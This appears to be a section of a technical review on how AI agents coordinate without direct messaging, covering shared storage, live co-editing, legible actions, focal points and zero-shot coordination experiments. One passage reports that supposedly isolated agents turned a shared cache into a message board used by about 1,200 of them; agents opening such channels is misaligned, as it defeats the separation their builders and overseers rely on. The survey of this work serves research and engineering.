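**Agents should use names that others will look for.** Here the task text supplied the names. In an early version with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents often made up names such as `calc` and `temp`. Most of what looked like sharing was an agent looking up its own entry and getting a value that another agent had since written over it. None of those 50 runs succeeded. In the shop, an entry's name could combine the bug's number with the name of the setting. Agents should also add entries instead of replacing them. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part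 5*, applies a theorem about distributed programs to agents: they can reach a consistent result without further coordination if they only add information, but they need some if they edit or withdraw it. A finding such as "the timeout is in seconds" can therefore go into a log that only grows. A note such as "A is working on bug 4" will eventually stop being true, so it needs a proper claim.

B should check for entries at the start and again just before it finishes. A program that refuses a submission until the agent has read the new entries would be safer than an instruction to check, just as blocking checkout was safer in the group-order tests.

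The experiment shows that agents use each other's output, but not that they intend to communicate. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their sums just as often when the store was private, although this proves little because they couldn't tell the two set-ups apart. The agents' recorded reasoning is better evidence. In the original main study, 381 agents with half a calculation read an entry that another agent had written, and only 21 referred to another agent or person. None of the 100 that used GPT-6 Astra did. The agents seem to have looked up a value that their task named without considering how it got there. An agent that reads such an entry therefore can't treat it as a commitment, because the writer may change or abandon it without thinking of the reader.

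Shared storage also connects agents that a builder meant to keep apart. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's test environments turned a shared software cache into a message board that about 1,200 of them used. The incident prompted Abrahamsson and colleagues' study. The study's tasks were much simpler, with at most 20 steps and four copies of the same model, so the rates in the table may not carry over to long coding jobs.

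### Watching edits as they happen

Agents can also work in one document and see each other's edits almost immediately. Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, built such a system on a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. This is a way of storing data that merges simultaneous edits by a fixed rule, so that every copy ends up identical and no edit is lost. The agents coordinate as follows:

1. One agent writes an outline of the program, with a TODO note wherever code is missing.
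2. Each of the other agents looks for a TODO without an owner and enters its own name.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If two agents entered their names at once, the merging rule keeps the same one in every copy, so only that agent goes ahead.
4. While they work, agents skip TODOs that others have finished, adopt their names and types, and back off if someone else is editing the same place.

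Step 3 is weaker than an atomic claim because it works only if the other agent's entry arrives within 50 milliseconds. Pugachev reports that updates took 50 milliseconds at the median and 200 at the 95th percentile, so two agents could occasionally start on the same TODO.

Pugachev compared up to five agents working in parallel with agents working in sequence on six small web pages, with 50 runs of each kind per page. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

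| Page | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in amount of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

Overall, the parallel agents were 13% slower. They were faster on pages with fairly independent parts and slower on the three whose parts share data, such as a timer that several displays have to follow. On those three they also wrote about two to three times as much code. Pugachev argues that this extra code explains the slowdown, because the parallel agents were faster per character on five of the six pages. That is true, but a user has to wait for the whole page, and the task didn't require a visualizer almost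 three times as long. It isn't clear why the agents wrote so much more, but each may have added its own checks and optimisations without regard to what the others were adding.

The merging never failed, but that guarantee covers only the characters in the file. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) points out that if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, both versions survive and the program no longer compiles. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs, found duplicate declarations and mismatched types, and puts the rate of semantic conflicts at 5 to 10%. But the same paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5 or 10%. So semantic conflicts certainly occur with live editing, but their frequency is unknown.

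Cho and Lee tested how much live editing helps on its own. One or two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had about ten minutes to write the software for a financial ledger, and the same model graded the results from 0 to 1 by a fixed list of criteria:

| Set-up | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Two agents in separate copies, merged at the end | 0.456 |
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents editing live in one workspace | 0.575 |
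| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 |
| The same, with tools for claiming files and broadcasting messages | 0.669 |

When agents worked on separate copies, the merge silently replaced one agent's main file with the other's. Live editing prevented this, but two agents editing live did barely better than one and used twice the computing. The largest improvement came with claims and messages, though Cho and Lee had only seven runs with instructions alone and don't claim to know its size. Claims plausibly help because they show B what A is about to write, while live edits show only what A is writing now.

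### Efficient actions and legible ones

If agents share neither a store nor a board, A can still show its intention through its actions. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient movement. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot's hand reaches for a green object next to a red one. The straight path is predictable, but for most of the way it could lead to either object. A path that bends away from the red object is longer but reveals the goal much sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible motion to handwriting, which is clearer when people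 write for others than when they write in their own diaries.

An agent can sometimes make its actions more legible by changing their order, without taking any extra steps. Suppose A is on an open grid and can step left, right, up or down. One task is three columns to the left and four rows up, and another is three columns to the right and four rows up, so each is seven steps away. If A wants the left task and takes its four upward steps first, B learns nothing about which task it wants during those steps. If A goes left first, B is 88% sure after one step and 98% sure after two, by the calculation from the corridor example with *β* = 1. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give a similar example from furniture assembly, where someone who collects all the parts of a cabinet's frame before starting to build makes it obvious that their partner can take the drawers.

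In other cases, A has to give something up to make its intention clear. In this map, `#` is a wall, and X and Y are doors that open only if one agent stands on each side. Only A knows which door the two need to open, and B can see A's moves. For simplicity, A never turns back, and B knows this.

```
. . . . . # # # # #
. # # # . X . . . .
. # # # . # # # # .
A . . . . # # # # B
# # # # . # # # # .
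# # # # . Y . . . .
```

Suppose the door is X. A's shortest route goes right along the corridor and then up, which takes 6 steps. B can't tell X from Y until A turns at the fork, on step 5. B then needs 5 more steps, so the door opens after 10. If A instead goes up at once and takes the passage along the top, it needs 8 steps. That passage is a 2-step detour for an agent heading to X but would be a 6-step detour for one heading to Y, so B is 98% sure of X after A's first step. B arrives after 6 steps and A after 8, so the door opens 2 steps sooner even though A walks 2 steps further.

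Whether this pays depends on how far B has to go. Let *a* be the length of A's clearer route, *r* the step at which the shorter route would reveal the goal, and *d* the distance B has to travel. If the clearer route reveals the goal earlier, it saves time exactly when

$$a < r + d$$

Here *a* is 8 and *r* is 5, so the detour pays if B is more than 3 steps away:

| B's distance to the door | Door opens, short route | Door opens, clear route |
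|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 14 | 10 |

The detour shortens the makespan, but the agents make 13 moves between them instead of 11. If each move uses tokens and waiting uses none, a team that cares more about saving tokens than about speed should take the short route. Sometimes the clear route saves both time and moves. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a follower that can't identify the leader's exit trails behind it, and the two need 18 moves. When the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut, and they need 16.

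Faria and colleagues tested the idea with a leader that knew the order of the goals and a follower that had to infer it. When the two had to collect food items together, the follower recognised the next item sooner if the leader acted legibly, by about 8 to 17 steps on grids of 10 × 10 and larger. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two.

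The second test had two hunters chasing seven prey. On the smallest grid, the legible leader's team needed about 90 steps instead of 113, but on the two larger grids it had no advantage. Faria and colleagues suspect that the prey clustered together while the leader was signalling. So a detour is less attractive when the goal can change or disappear in the meantime. The followers were programs that inferred goals with Bayes' rule, and a language model might not have noticed the signals.

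An agent can also exaggerate its actions too much. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerated movements helped people recognise a robot's goal up to a point, beyond which they became confused and less confident. An observer that includes "something else" among the possible goals would react the same way, because a very odd route fits none of the specific goals well.

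For coding agents, the order of work is the easiest thing to change, but B sees only what A uploads. Before looking for the cause of a bug, A could therefore create a branch called `bug-4-checkout-timeout` and upload a test that fails because of the bug. A has to write the test anyway, so uploading it early adds perhaps one step, or about 4,000 tokens on the earlier assumptions. This saves tokens on average if it lowers the chance of duplicating a 200,000-token fix by more than 2 percentage points.

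## Choosing compatible actions without an agreement

Traces and first moves that reveal an agent's intentions help only after an agent has acted. When the four agents in the shop start at the same time, the repository has no branches or failing tests from any of them, so each must pick a bug without knowing what the others will pick. Agents from different companies have the same problem when they work in one repository and can't message each other.

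Whether agents should make the same choice or different ones depends on what they are choosing. Choosing bugs to work on requires *dividing*, where each agent should choose differently. Choosing the unit for the timeout or the name for saving a shared result requires *matching*, where every agent should choose the same. An agent has to know which of these it faces, because a habit that helps with one usually hurts the other.

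### Why identical agents match more easily than they divide

Suppose agents A and B run the same model with the same instructions and the same list of bugs, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Both will pick the same bug. If they notice the clash and choose again, they will clash every time, because they have still seen the same things. A smarter model doesn't help, because both agents would still make the same choices.

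*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots standing between two charging bays that each hold one robot. Identical robots always head for the same bay. *LoopBench* (2025) uses a ring of agents that each want a different colour from their neighbours. If all the agents are red and all switch to blue, neighbours still match.

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two copies don't always agree. Let $p_k$ be the chance that one copy picks bug $k$. If both copies have the same chances and choose independently, then

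$$P(\text{match})=\sum_k p_k^2,\qquad P(\text{divide})=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

Anything that makes two identical agents more likely to choose the same task makes them less likely to choose different ones by the same amount. If each picks the easiest of ten bugs 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, they collide 38% of the time. If they pick evenly among all ten, they collide 10% of the time, which is the lowest rate they can achieve.

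Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version. When *N* identical agents choose among *K* tasks, the chance that all choose differently is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

For four agents and ten bugs this is 50.4%, the figure from the earlier calculation of duplicated work. Picking at random is the best that identical agents can do in one round with nothing to tell them apart. The losses add up over several rounds. Two agents that have to take eight targets, one each per step, finish in four steps at most 27% of the time.

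To do better, the agents need something that differs between them:

- **A label that everyone knows.** If the agents are numbered 0 to 3, each can take the bugs whose number leaves its own number as the remainder after division by 4. Agent 1 takes bugs 1, 5 and 9. No two agents ever collide, even if one of them reads the list after a bug has disappeared from it.
- **A private observation.** An agent that already has the payment code in its context can prefer payment bugs. This works only if the other agents have seen something different.
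- **Chance.** Each agent draws a bug at random, preferably with an ordinary random number generator, since a model that is asked to choose "at random" may still have favourites.

When a label is available, agents coordinate better by using it than by choosing at random. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers tests, telling philosophers to wait a random turn or two before grabbing a fork prevented deadlocks as well as a numbered grabbing order did, but they ate only 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 under the numbered order.

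But a label doesn't help agents coordinate without a rule for using it. Yuan and colleagues called one of two agents "Leader" and the other "Follower" and asked them to divide eight coloured balls. With the model's randomness switched off, neither this pair nor a pair without labels ever finished within the ten-step limit. The label "Leader" didn't determine which balls the leader should take. After every collision, both agents revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

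### Swarms that make the same choice

The matching branch names in Anthropic's game-building swarm came from this kind of similarity. Of the 30 agents, 18 chose "mvp-game-loop", so two agents drawn at random would have the same name at least 35% of the time, although there are endless possible names. That rate would be impressive if the agents had been trying to match, but branch names have to differ, so the matches were collisions.

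Anthropic also saw agents make similar choices in other settings. Several agents in a writing workshop, free to choose any subject, each titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a swarm that was asked to build something impressive, more than half of the agents built either ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images) or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to each other. Agents differ only in their context, the software around them and their model, so when these are alike, they are likely to make the same bad decisions.

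The most wasteful example was a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Frequent requests make sense for an agent whose rivals make few, but every agent reasoned the same way. The usual engineering remedy is for each agent to wait a random time after a refusal, and longer after each further one. Anthropic suggests that agents agree on such rules in a central forum, if they have one and are inclined to cooperate.

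### Matching on whatever stands out

People are surprisingly good at matching each other's choices without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that they look for an option that stands out and that they expect others to notice too. Such an option is now called a *focal point*. If two people must name the same number from 1 to 100 to win a prize, random choices succeed 1% of the time, but many people say 1, 50 or 100. The prize is the same whichever number they match on, but these numbers are easier to match on because each player expects the other to think of them.

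In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. Participants were told to pick any answer, to guess what a random partner would choose, or to coordinate with that partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1. For example, if ten people answer a four-option question and the votes split 6, 2, 1 and 1, the chance that two of them agree is 32/90, or 36%, which gives a score of 1.42.

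When told only to pick an option, the models matched each other more often than people did, as expected of agents with similar habits. Their advantage shrank when they were told to guess or coordinate. They kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. The models tended to choose the middle option.

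More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes it hurt. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then took the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so one agent's first option wasn't another's. Likewise, in the shop, "take the top item" helps with matching only if everyone sees the list in the same order.

Aharon and colleagues also tried three extra instructions. Asking for the option people would find most salient, or listing the features that tend to make options stand out, had little effect, but asking for the most culturally relevant option brought the models up to or above the human level. The main comparison uses open models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are now old. Models from the same family chose the same option more often than mixed groups did, so a builder can't assume that agents from two companies will find the same option obvious.

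In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared matching games with dividing games. They had two copies of a model play a single round without messages, and told each that the other was the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 is what the players get from a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both follow the same strategy and neither gains by changing it alone. On matching games, most of the 13 models scored above 0. On dividing games, several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 because the copies kept picking the same action.

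The two stronger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well on both. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on dividing. By the formula above, two copies with nothing to tell them apart could score no better than about 0, so these copies must have used some difference between them. They probably used their labels, Player 1 and Player 2, although Sinishaw and colleagues don't test this. Open models did much worse in games between teams of two or three agents, where most scores fell below 0 when each agent had three actions. The commercial models weren't tested in those games because of the cost.

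### Agreeing on who gives way

Agents with labels can divide tasks by each arriving at the same assignment. For example, A and B can avoid picking the same bug if both work out the same answer to "who should take the login bug?"

In a bargaining game studied by Aharon and colleagues, two players on a board each decide, for every disc, which of them should get it. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value. If they don't, both lose 20% of it. One sensible rule is to give each disc to the nearer player, and both players can see who that is. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that follows this rule. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about as much for itself, but the people who played with it averaged 18.8 points, compared with 32.0 for those who played with the larger model.

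Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, applied the idea to robots on a grid. Two to six simulated robots had to reach as many goals, one each, and the measure was the makespan. It worked like this:

1. Every robot's model saw the whole map and the distance from each robot to each goal. It ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once.
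2. When several robots wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of the model which of them should have it. The copies knew that the others were identical and were answering separately.
3. If all the copies named the same robot, it got the goal and the others took their next choice.
4. If not, the robots waited a step and tried once more, with the candidates listed in reverse order.
5. If they still disagreed, the simulation drew a winner at random.

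In the researchers' example, robots R1 and R2 both want goal G. R1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from the other goal, H. R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A fixed rule that favors the lowest-numbered robot gives G to R1, so R2 walks 8 steps to H and the makespan is 8. If both copies name R2 instead, R2 walks 4 steps to G, R1 walks 5 to H, and the makespan is 5.

The robots had 8,511 conflicts over 3,500 runs, and 82% of the conflicts involved two robots. Each run had a twin that started from the same rankings but settled conflicts by the lowest-number rule. The makespans are averages over completed runs:

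| Model | Agreed in the first round | Makespan, lowest number wins | Makespan, models decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

Two robots that each named a winner at random would agree half the time, and larger groups would agree much less often, so random naming would produce agreement in at most 43% of conflicts overall. Llama 3.1 8B was therefore not far above chance. Every model still beat the fixed rule on average, and the number of runs that failed to finish in 100 steps fell from 37 to 9. Qwen agreed nearly as often as the Gemma models, but its poor rankings led to 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as the Gemma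 models had.

The lowest-number rule is a weak baseline because it ignores the distances. Every robot had the full table of distances, so each could have run the same short program to check all 720 possible assignments of the six robots and choose the best, with an agreed rule for ties. This would have given perfect agreement and the shortest possible makespan, which averaged 13.17. The experiment is more useful for cases where no program can calculate which choice is best, as when two coding agents have to judge which of them would find it harder to give up the configuration file.

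There was also very little to make the models' answers differ, because Sinishaw and colleagues switched off the models' randomness in this study and the copies' questions differed only in which robot was asking. A builder might get still more agreement by leaving out which robot is asking and asking only which one should win.

### A signal that only seems natural

Copies of one model share habits, but independently developed agents may not. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied how well such agents cooperate in small games, including one called Cat and Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to say which it is. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, pay to remove the wall, or end the game. Both players get the same score:

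| What Alice does | What Bob does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall, which costs 5 | Names the animal he now sees | 5 |
| Uses the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Uses the light | Guesses, reading the signal as Alice meant it | 10 |
| Uses the light | Guesses, reading the signal the other way round | −10 |

The light could mean "cat" or "dog" equally well. If Bob always guesses and reads the light as Alice intended with probability *p*, their expected score is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*). This beats the certain 5 from removing the wall only if *p* is above 75%. Strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

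Most of the models did not do this. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and recognised that any meaning for the light was arbitrary. It still chose "on means cat", partly to avoid the wall penalty, and then decided that this was the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "light on = dog". Programs that models wrote to play the game also used conflicting conventions. Many sorted everything alphabetically, which puts cat before dog and off before on, but others put on before off. In German, alphabetical order puts the dog first, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

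Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games without this information and in about 5% with it. It apparently relied on its copy to default to the same signal, but its own choices weren't consistent enough for that to work. The smaller models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think started out playing the game correctly, so general ability doesn't predict success here.

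Hayler and colleagues propose that developers who can't agree on every convention should agree on a short statement of principles and put it in all their agents' instructions. Their statement asks an agent to check its plan before acting, and to avoid the plan if it uses a signal that could just as well have the opposite meaning or assigns roles that could just as well be swapped. With this statement, both models that were tested paired with copies of themselves removed the wall every time. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast had failed in 53% of games and GPT-5.2 in 9%. Pairs of different models also chose the wall consistently.

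However, the statement also makes agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can learn what each signal means in the early rounds and use it later. Without the statement, Grok averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both averaged exactly 50, because they gave up points for certainty in every round. On a bridge that breaks if both agents stand on it for too long, the statement raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, since each agent waited for the other to go first. The kitchen agents yielded to each other in the same way. A statement that forbids arbitrary roles can't fix this, because one agent has to go first and the choice of which one is arbitrary.

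An automatic search for a better statement produced a shorter one, which tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several readings of the situation. Grok did better overall with the shorter statement than with the handwritten one. In the shop, an agent following it would write "the timeout is 30000 milliseconds" rather than just "30000", which leaves the reader to guess the unit.

### Writing and testing a policy first

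A later study reached a much more optimistic result, and two of the same researchers took part in it. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had each agent prepare for a game in advance:

1. The agent read the rules and the goal, which was to do well with partners that other agents had developed independently.
2. It wrote a program for playing the game.
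3. It ran the program against copies of itself, recorded what it learned, and revised the program, for up to two hours.
4. It chose a final version, which then played without any further help from the model.

The agents couldn't see the simulator's code or use the internet, and each run worded the task differently. One test used six kitchens from Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game designed to expose partners that rely on private conventions. The table averages the scores over all six:

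| Method | With its own copy | With a policy from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that train with copies of themselves | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions during training | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with a varied group of partners | 58 | 16 |
| Coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Coding agent, GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Coding agent, Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

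The first row shows the problem most clearly. Networks that worked very well with copies of themselves were worse than useless with networks from another run of the same training. The coding agents lost little when they changed partners. They also beat earlier methods on Yokai, a cooperative card game. In a version with imperfect memory, the earlier method scored 0, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9, while people in a small comparison averaged 5.7. Programs written by different models also scored higher together than policies from separate runs of the best earlier method.

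This doesn't contradict the results on Cat and Dog, because the set-ups differ in several ways at once:

| | Hayler and colleagues | Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent plays | The model chooses each move, or writes a program in one attempt | A program that the agent has tested and revised |
| Models in the main tests | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and others of their time | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
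| Games | Small, often with one decision per player | Long, with time to watch and adapt to a partner |

Testing and revising seem essential, since Chirra and colleagues found that agents did not reliably get high scores without them. Weaker models scored lower with the same procedure. Testing against a copy can't by itself expose an arbitrary signal, because a program for Cat and Dog that uses "on means cat" would score a perfect 10 against itself. The agent also has to think about partners it can't test with, and Claude Fable 5.1's notes show it writing alternative partners to try its program against. When the researchers told agents to maximise their score with copies instead, the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners widened, most of all for the strongest models.

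The agents may also have benefited from reading about these games during training. Both Claude models could name all six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, but its programs still beat every earlier method. The agents' programs also beat every earlier method on two newly designed kitchens. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain these results, although models trained on similar text may still share useful expectations.

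When partners can agree on conventions in advance, writing them down works better than leaving agents to guess. In Hanabi, a card game of hints, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points out of 25 when paired with a bot that follows the conventions of a community of human players. Given a written description of those conventions, they averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 the bot scores when paired with itself. The strongest earlier methods score over 24 with partners trained like themselves but no more than 5.6 with this bot.

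### Thinking about the others, or about the situation

A builder could also tell each agent to think about what the others will do, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2026) had ten agents guess numbers that should add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55 and everyone guesses 5, the total is 50. If everyone then guesses 6, the total is 60, and the group can keep alternating between the two forever. To reach 55, the agents must guess different numbers, for example with five staying at 5 and five moving to 6.

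Riedl compared three groups of agents: one with plain instructions, one in which each agent had an invented personality, and one in which agents had personalities and were also told to think about what the others might do. Only the last group settled into stable, complementary roles. The personalities gave the agents different starting points, and thinking about the others seems to have turned these into lasting differences. However, the three groups solved the task about equally often, so the roles didn't clearly improve performance. Results also depended on the model, and Llama-8B mostly failed.

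Thinking about others had a larger effect in the dining philosophers tests, where an instruction to do so cut Hasan and BusiReddyGari's deadlock rate from 90% to 5%. Both of these tasks require dividing. Yuan and colleagues checked what happens to matching. Two agents had ten steps to take eight targets. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, in another only if both chose it together, and the third mixed the two. The agents all ran Qwen3.5-35B, and the table shows how often they took every target:

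| Instruction | Dividing | Matching | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Choose the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions (Hayler and colleagues' statement) | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Predict the other agent and respond to it | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Work out what the situation requires | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

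Predicting the other agent's choice improved results in the dividing games but worsened them in the matching games. The predictions were over 90% accurate in the matching games, where the agents hardly needed them, and only about 30% accurate in the dividing games. When an agent imagines what an identical partner would do, it mostly finds the same indecision between equally good options that it has itself.

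With the method in the last row, an agent first asks whether the roles already determine who does what, and whether each target needs only one agent, several at once, or several in sequence. It then puts the targets in a standard order and takes the part that belongs to its role. Without the second question, success in the mixed games fell from 99.3% to 18.0%.

This near-perfect score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because its questions fit the test closely and the instruction to use a standard order is itself a convention that the researchers supplied. The method also beat the others in a game where five agents harvest a shared resource. It kept the resource alive for 85% of the rounds on average, compared with 32% for agents that predicted each other's actions. The predicting agents expected the others to harvest and hurried to harvest first, much like the agents that flooded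 the job queue. In Overcooked, the method's advantage disappeared when the predicting agents also received the two questions.

*Great Minds Think Alike* (ICML 2026) identifies in advance the situations where agents are likely to make conflicting or redundant choices and turns them into plain-language rules. At run time, each agent looks up the rules that fit its situation and adds them to its instructions, without sending any messages. On three benchmarks of household and similar tasks, agents using this method cooperated better than those using the comparison methods, and the method took less time than exchanging messages.

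The shop could base its rule on the log of past merges. If fixes for payment bugs keep conflicting in the configuration file, the rule could be "when your bug concerns payments, add a new setting instead of changing an existing one, and put the unit in its name". Two agents unaware of each other could then add separate timeouts, `refund_timeout_ms` and `checkout_timeout_ms`, without changing a value that the other relies on.
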